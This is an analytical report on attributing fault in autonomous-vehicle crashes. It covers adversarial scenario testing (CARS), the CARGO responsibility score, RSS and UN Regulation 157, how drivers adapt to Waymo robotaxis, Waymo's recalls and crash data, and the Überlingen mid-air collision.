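Engineers often test driving software by having another simulated vehicle try to hit it. The raw number of crashes is a poor measure of the software, because no driver could have avoided some of them. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARS, a system that uses replays to separate these crashes from the avoidable ones.

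1. The driving software under test controls one car in a simulation built from recorded traffic. The main data come from Boston and Singapore.
2. A classifier scores the surrounding vehicles by how well placed they are to cause a conflict, and the highest-scoring one becomes the attacker. The role passes to another vehicle only if that vehicle scores highest for five steps in a row.
3. A generative model drives the attacker. It first learns from recorded driving, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for closing in on the tested car and hitting it.
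4. After a crash, the simulator replays the scene with the attacker's movements fixed. The tested car follows the same path as before, but a reference driver controls its braking.
5. If the reference driver avoids the crash, CARS attributes the original crash to the tested software.

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the main reference driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM). It is "fuzzy" because it treats danger as a matter of degree, using two scores from 0 to 1. The first measures the danger that the car couldn't stop if the vehicle ahead braked hard. As this score rises, the model brakes gently, up to 4 m/s². The second measures imminent danger and raises the braking from 4 to 6 m/s². At 0.5, the first score alone produces braking of 2 m/s², and the second produces 5 m/s². The model reacts after 0.75 seconds and builds up its braking gradually.

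The first version of Regulation 157 used the model driver described above, which came from Japan. The Joint Research Centre submitted FSM to the UN working group in June 2021, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, and industry groups raised concerns about the proposed performance model the following month. The amended regulation offers FSM as a second model, and both models are guidance. Xiao and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe FSM as the model the regulation prescribes.

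CARS produced 408 crashes in the main test. The table compares it with three other methods of generating crashes, STRIVE, SafeSim and Bezier-CAT. The middle columns give the share of each method's crashes that a reference driver avoided. The last column gives the share of time steps in which the attacker exceeded limits on acceleration or its rate of change.

| Method | FSM | Japanese model | RSS | Infeasible steps |
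|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.08% |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.39% |

With the older methods, then, testers learned nothing about the software's faults from most crashes. CARS did nearly as well against two other driving programs without retraining, and FSM attributed 87.8% and 86.0% of those crashes. The share fell to 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% at a German roundabout, where braking alone is less often enough to avoid a crash.

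The reward that Xiao and colleagues publish for CARS has no term for the reference driver, although they present the system as aiming for attributable crashes. It rewards approach and collision, and the attribution comes afterwards. The high share of attributable crashes probably comes more from the attacker's realistic movements than from the reward, since a version with a simpler generative model scored only 45.2%.

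All three reference drivers avoided the same 73.8% of the CARS crashes, and none of them avoided another 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether the software was at fault depends on which reference driver is used.

### Why the figure is a lower bound

FSM avoided 88.7% of the crashes, but a higher share may have been preventable. Xiao and colleagues prove this in two steps.

1. FSM only brakes. If it avoids a crash, then at least one way of braking avoids it.
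2. Braking is one of the things a driver can do. If some way of braking avoids the crash, then so does at least one way of driving.

A crash that FSM fails to avoid in a replay may still have been avoidable. A driver who brakes earlier than FSM might have stopped in time, and a driver who steers might have avoided a crash that no braking could prevent.

By the same reasoning, a crash counts as preventable if any of the three reference drivers avoids it in a replay. At least one of them did so for 97.8% of the crashes, so that figure is a better lower bound on the preventable share than 88.7%.

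A weak point in the proof is how the replay calculates speed. At each moment, the replay takes the tested car's original speed and subtracts the speed that the reference driver's braking would have removed. If the tested car was already braking, the two decelerations add up, and the replayed car may brake harder than the 6 m/s² that FSM permits. The bound holds only for replays that stay within physical limits.

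The replay also assumes that the attacker would have moved exactly the same way whatever the tested car did. A crash can be preventable without being anyone's fault, so a lower bound on preventable crashes is not necessarily a lower bound on crashes that are someone's fault.

### Dividing blame among several agents

Replaying an event with only one agent's behavior changed at a time can leave nobody to blame. For example, if a motion passes by eleven votes to none, no single voter could have changed the result, so by this test none of them made a difference.

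Chockler and Halpern deal with such cases in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent. In the eleven-to-none vote, five other voters would have to switch to make the result six to five. Each voter in the majority then has a degree of 1/6. If the vote had been six to five from the start, each of the six would have had a degree of 1. The degrees are not shares of a fixed total, and in these two examples they add up to more than 1.

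Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for the degree of responsibility an agent could have expected to have, given what it knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each had a one-in-ten chance of firing the live bullet.

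Blame is harder to assign in driving and other sequential tasks, because each action changes the choices that everyone faces later. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic therefore compare whole policies in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021). For every group of agents, they calculate how much better the team would have done if that group had used its best policies while the others kept theirs. A blame method then turns these numbers into a score for each agent.

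Suppose two cars collide at a merge, causing a loss of 1, and the crash would have been avoided if either car or both had yielded. Scoring each car by the loss it could have prevented on its own gives each a blame of 1, so the total is twice the actual loss. If the crash was avoidable only by both cars acting differently, the same method gives each a blame of 0. The Shapley value, which Mu and Najib used for the junction in snow, gives each car a blame of one half in both cases.

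Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic found that the Shapley value does not always reward an agent for adopting a better policy. Another standard method, the Banzhaf index, can assign blame that adds up to more than the loss. Their method avoids both problems but leaves part of the loss unassigned.

### CARGO: training on a responsibility score

The methods described so far assign blame after the event. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) instead calculates a responsibility score during training and uses it to decide which agents must change most. The agents are simulated automated cars that learn to merge from a slip road onto a main road, among other cars that follow standard models of human driving.

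CARGO first estimates the risk of each possible action, such as accelerating or changing lane. A generative model produces eight possible futures for each affected car over the next five steps, and a second model predicts their safety costs from collisions and near-collisions. The tail risk ρ(a) of action a is the average cost of the worst two futures.

It then constructs a safer version of the car's current policy π:

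π_safe(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−β ρ(a)).

This makes risky actions less likely, and a larger β makes the policy more cautious. The car's responsibility at each step is the tail risk of what it did minus the average tail risk under π_safe. CARGO adds up this excess over all affected cars, weighted by how strongly the first car influences each, and averages it over the episode. Negative differences count as zero, so lower risk to one car can't cancel higher risk to another.

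Suppose a car accelerates half the time, with a tail risk of 3, and slows down the other half, with a tail risk of 1. With β = 1, as in the experiments, the safer policy slows down 88% of the time and has an average risk of 1.24. The car's responsibility is 1.76 when it accelerates and zero when it slows down.

However, the reference policy depends on how the car usually behaves, so a habitually reckless agent can escape blame. If the same car accelerates 99% of the time, its "safer" policy still accelerates 93% of the time and has an average risk of 2.86. Its responsibility for accelerating is then only 0.14, although the action is just as dangerous as before. The careful driver in Regulation 157 is a fixed standard that doesn't depend on the agent's behavior.

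In each training update, CARGO first looks for a policy that earns more reward. If the estimated safety costs stay within their limits, it accepts that policy without using the responsibility scores. Otherwise it looks for a similar policy that meets the limits and also lowers each car's predicted risk by an amount that grows with the car's score. If it can't satisfy these requirements, it loosens them, then drops them, and as a last resort keeps the old policy. CARGO uses these steps only in training, so nothing checks the trained cars' risk as they drive.

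Teng and colleagues tested CARGO against seven other methods in 300 episodes at each traffic density. An episode succeeds if every car from the slip road merges and nobody crashes. The "best other" columns give the best result among the seven on each measure.

| Traffic | Success, CARGO | Success, best other | Crashes, CARGO | Crashes, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | 83.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
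| Medium | 50.7% | 48.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| High | 31.0% | 18.7% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

In dense traffic, CARGO had less than half as many crashes as the next-best method, but nearly two thirds of its episodes ended with neither a crash nor a completed merge.

To measure what the responsibility score contributes, Teng and colleagues trained a version that spreads the corrections evenly over all cars. In dense traffic, its crash rate was 6.7%, compared with 4.7% with the score, a small difference given the variation between runs. But its success rate was only 13%, compared with 31%, and its average speed was 13.9 m/s, compared with 22.0 m/s. Aiming the corrections at particular cars therefore seems mainly to keep the others from driving too cautiously.

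None of this shows that the score finds the car that caused the danger. Teng and colleagues announce a test of that but report no result. They do test whether CARGO can tell which cars influence which, using three cars that partly copy one another and partly follow a hidden shared preference. When direct copying was weakest, CARGO found the two true influences in over 90% of cases, but it also reported two false ones, one in 68% of cases and the other in 57%. Such errors affect the responsibility score, because influence determines how much each affected car counts.

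### One reckless cut-in, two verdicts

Suppose car A is travelling at 25 m/s and car B, in the next lane, at 15 m/s. B swerves in front of A, and A hits it from behind. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so by the formula in Regulation 157 the system should avoid the crash if the gap is more than 11.8 metres. The table covers two versions of this crash and a third in which another car, C, swerves in from the opposite side at the same moment.

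| What happened | Responsible under RSS | Replay with A driven carefully | Replay with B staying in its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 15 m, A never brakes | B | No crash | No crash |
| Gap of 6 m, A brakes at once | B | Crash | No crash |
| B and C both swerve in 6 m ahead | B and C | Crash | Crash |

In the first crash, only B is responsible under RSS, as in any reckless cut-in, even though A neglected its duty to avoid a crash when it safely could. The replays show that either driver could have prevented the crash, so they share the blame. If A is the automated car and a regulator replays only that car's behaviour, the crash counts as A's failure and B's recklessness does not affect the result.

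The two tests give the same result for the second crash. Even with no delay, A would need 8.3 metres to lose its closing speed at 6 m/s², so only B could have prevented the crash. But a test applied only to A would class the crash as unpreventable and assign fault to nobody.

Replaying the third crash with one car's behavior changed at a time also assigns no fault, because A hits C if B stays away and hits B if C stays away. RSS avoids this problem because it evaluates each pair of cars separately. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives B and C a degree of responsibility of one half each, because one other change is needed before the crash depends on either of them.

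The replay verdict on A also depends on the choice of reference driver. A driver who reacts only when B is over the line, and takes 0.75 seconds to start braking, needs 15.8 metres to stop. This driver would still hit B at about 3 m/s in the first crash, so A would be cleared.

The verdict also depends on where the replay starts. If the speed limit was 20 m/s, A was speeding before B swerved. In a replay that begins at the swerve, A keeps its speed and the second crash is unpreventable. If the replay puts A at 20 m/s with the same gap, the closing speed is only 5 m/s, the formula requires only 3.8 metres, and A could have avoided the crash.

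### Who answers in law

Both tests can find an automated car at fault, but a car can't pay damages or a fine. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls for responsibility and liability to remain clear under the new UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

Traffic law has usually relied on there being a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a robotaxi for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because nobody was driving. Since July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 has allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which in practice is the company that holds the vehicle's state permit. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles oversees these companies and can suspend their permits.

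Such a notice alleges that the car broke a traffic law, so it is closer to RSS's test than to a replay. A robotaxi that stays in its lane and brakes too late for a reckless cut-in may not have broken any specific traffic rule, even if a careful driver would have stopped. The people injured can still sue the company for negligence or for a defective product. California courts divide damages by each party's share of the fault, so both the driver who cut in and the robotaxi's operator may have to pay.

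## Robotaxis and the human drivers who adapt to them

RSS and the careful-driver test both rely on assumptions about how other people drive, drawn from traffic in which nearly every driver is human. People who meet robotaxis every day can learn how the cars react and drive differently around them, and the operator can change its software in response. Either change counts as drift if it breaks an assumption that others rely on. The best-documented case is Alphabet's Waymo, whose robotaxis operated in 15 US cities in November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

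### The yielding game

If a car always gives way, other people gain by going first. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) bases this prediction on the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. His main example is a pedestrian who wants to cross in front of a car.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian saves time | Crash |
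| Pedestrian waits | Both lose time | Car saves time |

A pedestrian and a driver each do best by going if the other will yield, and by yielding if the other will go. This gives two stable outcomes, and which one occurs usually depends on local convention. On most streets the pedestrian waits, even with the right of way, because a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more and the driver may be drunk or distracted. If a self-driving car always yields, the pedestrian can go every time, provided that the car has room to stop.

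A simple calculation shows how much depends on the car's reliability. Suppose that going first saves time worth t, a crash costs c, and the car yields with probability p. Going is better than waiting if

p > c / (c + t).

A driver who considers a crash 10,000 times as bad as waiting should go ahead of another car only if they are more than 99.99% sure that it will yield. They can't be that sure of a stranger who may be looking at a phone, but they might be that sure of a robotaxi.

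Millard-Ball extends the argument to cyclists and to self-driving cars that cut in on one another, and it applies equally to human drivers. This complicates assume-guarantee contracts because the guarantee can undermine the assumption. If other drivers know that a car will avoid every collision it can, they have less reason to leave it room.

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, model a pedestrian and a car approaching the same spot as a game with many turns. On each turn, both choose whether to move one square or two. Slowing down loses time, but they crash if they arrive together. If both play their best strategies, each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer. A car that always yields may never get through a busy area. If it occasionally refuses to yield, it will make progress, because some pedestrians will wait rather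 than take the small risk of a collision.

Camara and Fox consider it unethical to program a car to crash deliberately, so they look for milder deterrents, such as sounding the horn or driving uncomfortably close. In their experiments, how much people cared about avoiding a collision depended heavily on the setting. Volunteers walking towards each other in a laboratory behaved as though a collision were no worse than a delay of about three seconds. People facing a simulated car in virtual reality cared far more about avoiding a collision than about saving time.

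*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 50 drivers in a simulator dealt with three kinds of self-driving car at a junction. One always yielded, one never did, and the third imitated human drivers. The simulator matched the car's speed to the driver's, so both arrived at about the same time. The table gives the share of trials in which the human went first.

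| Right of way | Car always yields | Car imitates humans | Car never yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 72% | 45% | 4% |
| Unclear | 73% | 60% | 6% |
| Human driver | 81% | 69% | 5% |

With the car that always yielded, people usually went first whether or not they had the right of way. This result is partly built into the experiment, since a car that stops leaves the junction free. Each driver also had only about a dozen trials, too few to show what people do after months of sharing the road with such cars.

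### Cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) looked for the effect on real roads. Waymo publishes short recordings from its cars that track every nearby vehicle ten times a second. The researchers selected 25,906 recordings in which the Waymo car kept moving at a reasonable speed, and searched them for vehicles that changed lanes into a spot less than 25 metres ahead of another car. They found 706 such cut-ins in front of a Waymo and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars that were within 75 metres of a Waymo, so both groups come from the same traffic.

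They measured the gap, from bumper to bumper, at the moment the other vehicle crossed into the lane.

| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Median speed of the vehicle cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

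Drivers thus left about 2 metres less in front of a Waymo. Cut-ins in front of Waymos also happened at higher speeds, so Alhuraish and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. That left 291 and 1,007 cut-ins in the two groups, and most of the difference remained. The effect is modest, though. If one cut-in is picked at random from each full group, the Waymo has the smaller gap about 57% of the time.

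The result is reversed for the smallest gaps. Drivers left less than 5 metres in 14.4% of cut-ins in front of human drivers but in only 9.1% of those in front of a Waymo. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking prevents such small gaps from lasting. But if drivers were simply cutting in as closely as a robotaxi would allow, we might expect more of these gaps in front of a Waymo.

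Two of the measurements are also inconsistent. For Waymos, the median of the smallest distance during the lane change is 12.1 metres, which is more than the median gap at the start. This is impossible under the researchers' definitions of the two measures. The medians differ by roughly the length of a car, so perhaps one measure is the distance between the vehicles' centres.

### Exploitation or good judgment

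Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car they know will give way, or they may have learned, perhaps unconsciously, that pulling in front of a car that brakes reliably is less risky. As evidence of exploitation, they cite the larger speed difference, which they describe as a higher closing speed.

This gets the direction of the speed difference wrong. The paper subtracts the speed of the car behind from the speed of the vehicle cutting in, so a positive value means that the vehicle in front is pulling away. The gap was closing in only 61 of the 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo. In the other 91.4%, the vehicle cutting in was at least as fast as the robotaxi, although one passage of the paper states the reverse. At the median speed advantage, the median gap of 7.6 metres grows to 13.3 metres in three seconds if neither vehicle changes speed.

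Pulling in close ahead of a slower car is ordinary driving, so the speed data fit good judgment at least as well as exploitation. A widening gap can still become dangerous if the driver in front brakes. In the one cut-in that Alhuraish and colleagues replay in detail, the other driver started out faster than the Waymo but braked while moving in. The gap shrank to 5 metres, with the cars 1.1 seconds from a collision.

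Waymo's own driving may explain some of the difference too. Its cars keep more distance from the vehicle ahead, which gives other drivers more room to move in. The recordings also contain only the gaps that drivers took, so they can't show whether drivers refuse fewer gaps in front of a robotaxi.

Earlier researchers tested how people react to automated cars on closed courses or with a few volunteers. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) summarise several of these experiments in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*. In a 2022 field test with 18 people, Soni and colleagues found that drivers accepted smaller gaps around an automated car. In a 2020 experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that drivers following an automated car changed their behaviour only if they could see that it was automated. This is relevant to Millard-Ball's prediction because people can exploit a robotaxi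 only if they recognise it, and Waymo's cars are easy to recognise.

Chung and colleagues analysed 7,636 lane changes from Waymo's recordings. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the drivers into two groups, which they labelled "cooperative" and "defective". Cooperative drivers took longer to change lanes, crossed at a shallower angle and gained less speed. Human drivers fell into the cooperative group in 61% of their lane changes in front of a Waymo and 57% of those in front of another human. By this measure they were slightly more cooperative with the robotaxis, which is hard to reconcile with widespread exploitation.

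The same researchers estimated what each driver stood to gain or lose and looked for social dilemmas, in which both would do better by cooperating but each has some reason not to. About 4% of cases were dilemmas for the driver changing lanes, and about 11% were dilemmas for the driver behind. The game of chicken was the rarest type, with 4 cases for drivers changing lanes and 54 for drivers behind. When the researchers simulated repeated encounters using these payoffs, cooperation increased over time regardless of the share of automated cars.

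These results don't refute Millard-Ball, whose main example was a pedestrian at a crossing. Chung and colleagues also studied only completed lane changes. They warn that the recordings contain inaccuracies and say that they aimed to develop a method. Some people do exploit robotaxis. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* describes a driver who goes first at stop signs, even when it isn't her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop.

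### A typical cut-in under RSS

The medians for cut-ins in front of a Waymo correspond to a robotaxi at 12.4 m/s and another car at 14.4 m/s. With the same example values as before, the RSS safe distance is

3.7 + 0.1 + 21.1 − 13.0 ≈ 12 metres.

The median gap of 7.6 metres is well short of the required distance. For cut-ins in front of human drivers, the medians give speeds of about 9.4 m/s for the car behind and 10.5 m/s for the car in front. The table compares the required distances with the gaps drivers left. It describes an illustrative case rather than a particular event because it combines separate medians.

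| Car behind | Response time | Safe distance | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.3 s | 12.0 m | 7.6 m |
| Human-driven | 0.3 s | 8.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Human-driven | 1 s | 19.8 m | 9.6 m |

With a more realistic human response time of one second, the gap that drivers leave in front of a human driver is 10 metres too short, while the gap they leave in front of the Waymo is only 4 metres too short. If humans could respond as fast as the example robotaxi, the human driver would have enough room and the Waymo too little. A smaller gap can therefore be safer when the car behind it reacts quickly, which again supports the explanation that drivers judge the risk correctly.

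Rule 2 of RSS requires drivers to leave room when they move into another car's path. If the typical cut-in breaks this rule, the assumption that other drivers follow it fails in everyday traffic as well as in rare, reckless manoeuvres. The theorem that a compliant car is never responsible for a crash still holds, but it protects passengers less, because another driver would be responsible under RSS for more of the possible crashes.

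Suppose the other car cuts in 7.6 metres ahead of the robotaxi and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². If the robotaxi does only what RSS requires of a rear car, braking at 4 m/s² after its response time, it hits the stationary car at about 5.9 m/s (21 km/h). It would need to brake at about 5.1 m/s² or harder to avoid the crash. Safety then depends on the duty to avoid a crash where possible, the grip of the road, and how rarely drivers brake hard just after cutting in.

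Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars leave at least 2 metres of extra room when there is traffic in the next lane. This would compensate for the smaller gaps, but the extra room might also invite more cut-ins.

Fault depends on the speed of the car cutting in and how hard other cars are assumed to brake, as well as on the size of the gap. If the car cutting in were travelling at 17 m/s, the safe distance would be only 6.9 metres, and the same gap of 7.6 metres would be enough. The gap would also be enough if regulators allowed the assumption that other cars brake at no more than 5.5 m/s², which would reduce the safe distance to 6.1 metres. In either case, the robotaxi would have the ordinary duties of a rear car and would be responsible for a crash if it failed to meet them.

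The careful-driver test could give yet another answer. The cut-in formula in UN Regulation 157 covers only vehicles slower than the automated car, so it would not apply to most of these events. An investigator would instead have to ask whether a careful driver in the robotaxi's place could have avoided the crash. In this example, braking hard would have prevented it.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

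For years Waymo's cars were among the most deferential on the road. If one reached a four-way stop at the same time as another driver, it let the other driver go first. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported that this had changed. Passengers and other drivers in San Francisco described cars that accelerated as soon as a light turned green, passed closer to other vehicles and sometimes changed lanes without signalling. One Waymo startled a pedestrian by starting to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it.

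Chris Ludwick, a director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco's busy traffic, which overly passive cars disrupt. He also said traffic rules can conflict. A driver should neither cross a double yellow line nor block traffic, so Waymo's cars now cross the line to get round a stopped delivery truck. In a radio interview published as WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said the company denied making the cars bend rules on purpose.

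Ludwick did not say that drivers had been exploiting the cars, but the change fits Camara and Fox's solution, since a car that sometimes takes its turn gives others a reason to wait. The change is also drift for anyone who had come to rely on the old behaviour. The Austin driver who goes first because "that automatic car" will stop is now making a less reliable assumption. No traffic rule entitles her to make it, but a collision would still injure people.

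A software update in the same period broke an assumption that the law does protect. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account to the US road-safety regulator, explains what happened next:

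1. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses.
2. With the new prediction method, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way.
3. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions resulting from this fault. It updated the software in November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The recall report does not connect the fault with the decision to drive more assertively. But the case shows how changing a car's assumptions about others can change its behavior, so that it no longer does what they expect.

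The update may not have solved the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board says it is examining incidents with school buses in Austin in January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Austin's school district recorded thousands of cases of the same offence in one school year and attributed the vast majority to human drivers, School Bus Fleet reported.

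California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the company's cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo told Paoletto that the incidents at the construction site caused no injuries or collisions. It restricted its freeway driving in other states while it reviewed the cars' performance. Later that month the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

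### Crash rates and blame

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report minor incidents that most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers had to filter the reports before making the comparison. They removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents from the companies' 2021 to 2024 reports, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of them in about 50 million miles, or one such crash every 780,000 miles.

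Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Overall, crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent and single-vehicle crashes were 85% less frequent. The reduction in crashes involving more than one vehicle, which also depend on other drivers, must therefore have been less than 68%.

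IIHS counted every crash involving a Waymo, whoever caused it, which makes the figure useful for studying drift. Suppose drivers began cutting in so closely that robotaxis crashed twice as often. If the robotaxis always responded properly, they would still bear no blame under RSS, so a record of blame would show no change even though the crash rate had doubled. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the news site Ars Technica concluded in 2025 that human drivers had caused the vast majority of Waymo's reported crashes. Those crashes would hardly count against Waymo in a test of blame, but they are part of the risk its passengers face.

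Crash rates also don't show whether a careful driver would have avoided a crash, or whether a robotaxi's sudden braking led two other cars to collide. They exclude the incidents at school buses and closed lanes, where robotaxis broke rules that protect children and road workers but hit nobody.

The IIHS data also end in 2024, before Waymo made its cars more assertive, so the 68% reduction describes their more deferential driving. Measuring the effect of the change would take the same comparison for later years, which depends on mileage figures that US rules do not require companies to report. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates or see whether the rates change as people get used to the cars.

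## Two collisions between agents with mismatched expectations: Überlingen and the DARPA Urban Challenge

As robotaxis and the people around them adjust to each other, their expectations can gradually diverge. Two agents can also collide without either of them changing, if they followed different rules for the same situation from the start. Investigators used recorded data to reconstruct two such collisions almost second by second. One was between two jets over the German town of Überlingen in 2002, and the other was between two driverless cars in a robot race in California in 2007.

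### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard computer that acts as a last line of defence if they fail. It needs no ground equipment, because it questions the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply by radio with their altitude. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German air accident bureau's account of the Überlingen collision, describes how the version in use at the time worked at high altitude:

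1. Every second, TCAS calculates how long it will be until the two aircraft are closest to each other.
2. At 48 seconds it announces "traffic, traffic". The pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet.
3. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft would pass too close in height, it issues an order called a resolution advisory. These orders only ever tell a crew to change or limit its climb or descent.
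4. The two computers coordinate by radio, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". If both computers pick the same direction at the same moment, a fixed tie-break makes one of them switch.
5. TCAS assumes that the crew starts the manoeuvre within five seconds. The normal rate is 1,500 feet per minute, and a stronger order can raise this to 2,500.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level, 50 feet apart in height, and TCAS issues its orders 36 seconds before their paths cross, as it did at Überlingen. A crew that reacts after five seconds, with the gentle acceleration assumed in the design of TCAS, will have climbed or descended about 740 feet by the crossing. The vertical distance between the aircraft then depends on what the other crew does.

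| Other crew's response | Vertical gap at the crossing |
|---|---|
| Follows its order | about 1,500 ft |
| Stays level | about 800 ft |
| Manoeuvres against its order at the same rate | about 50 ft |

TCAS can therefore tolerate a crew that does nothing, but not one that moves the wrong way. In assume-guarantee terms, each crew guarantees that it will not manoeuvre against its order and assumes that the other crew will not either. This is the same circular arrangement as in the example of the two robots at the doorway.

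### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. A Tupolev 154M with 69 people on board was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at right angles.

A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, which management had tolerated on quiet nights for years. A delayed Airbus needed guidance to a nearby airport, so he was working at two screens and on two radio frequencies. Maintenance had switched off his visual collision alert and the direct telephone lines to other control centres. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone.

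To keep the required separation, the controller had to tell the Tupolev to descend by 21:33:49 UTC. He did so a minute later.

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller starts telling the crew to descend to 35,000 ft |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot complies | TCAS orders a climb, just as the crew begins to descend |
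| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
| 21:35:19 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS orders a faster climb |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot who had no duties on that flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot mentioned the instruction again eight seconds before the collision, but nobody acted on it. Meanwhile, the controller had told the crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet and to their right, when it was to their left.

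The Boeing's crew followed both TCAS orders. According to the BFU, the second order reduced the height difference between the aircraft, because both were now descending. The Boeing crew's radio report was the last chance to reveal the conflict. The controller missed it, partly because both Boeing pilots spoke at once and partly because the Airbus was calling on the other frequency. The Tupolev's crew did not react to the report either.

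### Two orders and no clear priority

TCAS depended on every crew following TCAS instructions over the controller's, but the rules did not clearly require this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller had priority.

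The two crews' instructions and training also differed. The Boeing's operator told its pilots never to manoeuvre against a TCAS order, and they had practised this in a simulator. The Tupolev's manual contained the same prohibition, but it also ranked air traffic control as the main way to avoid collisions and listed the response to a climb order as a recommendation. The Tupolev's pilots had no simulator training with TCAS.

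Each party therefore had different expectations about what would happen next. The Boeing's pilots could expect the other aircraft to climb or stay level. The Tupolev's commander had just heard that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet, and the BFU suggests that he may not have known that TCAS normally sends the other aircraft in the opposite direction. The controller did not know about either TCAS order because the system did not transmit them to the ground.

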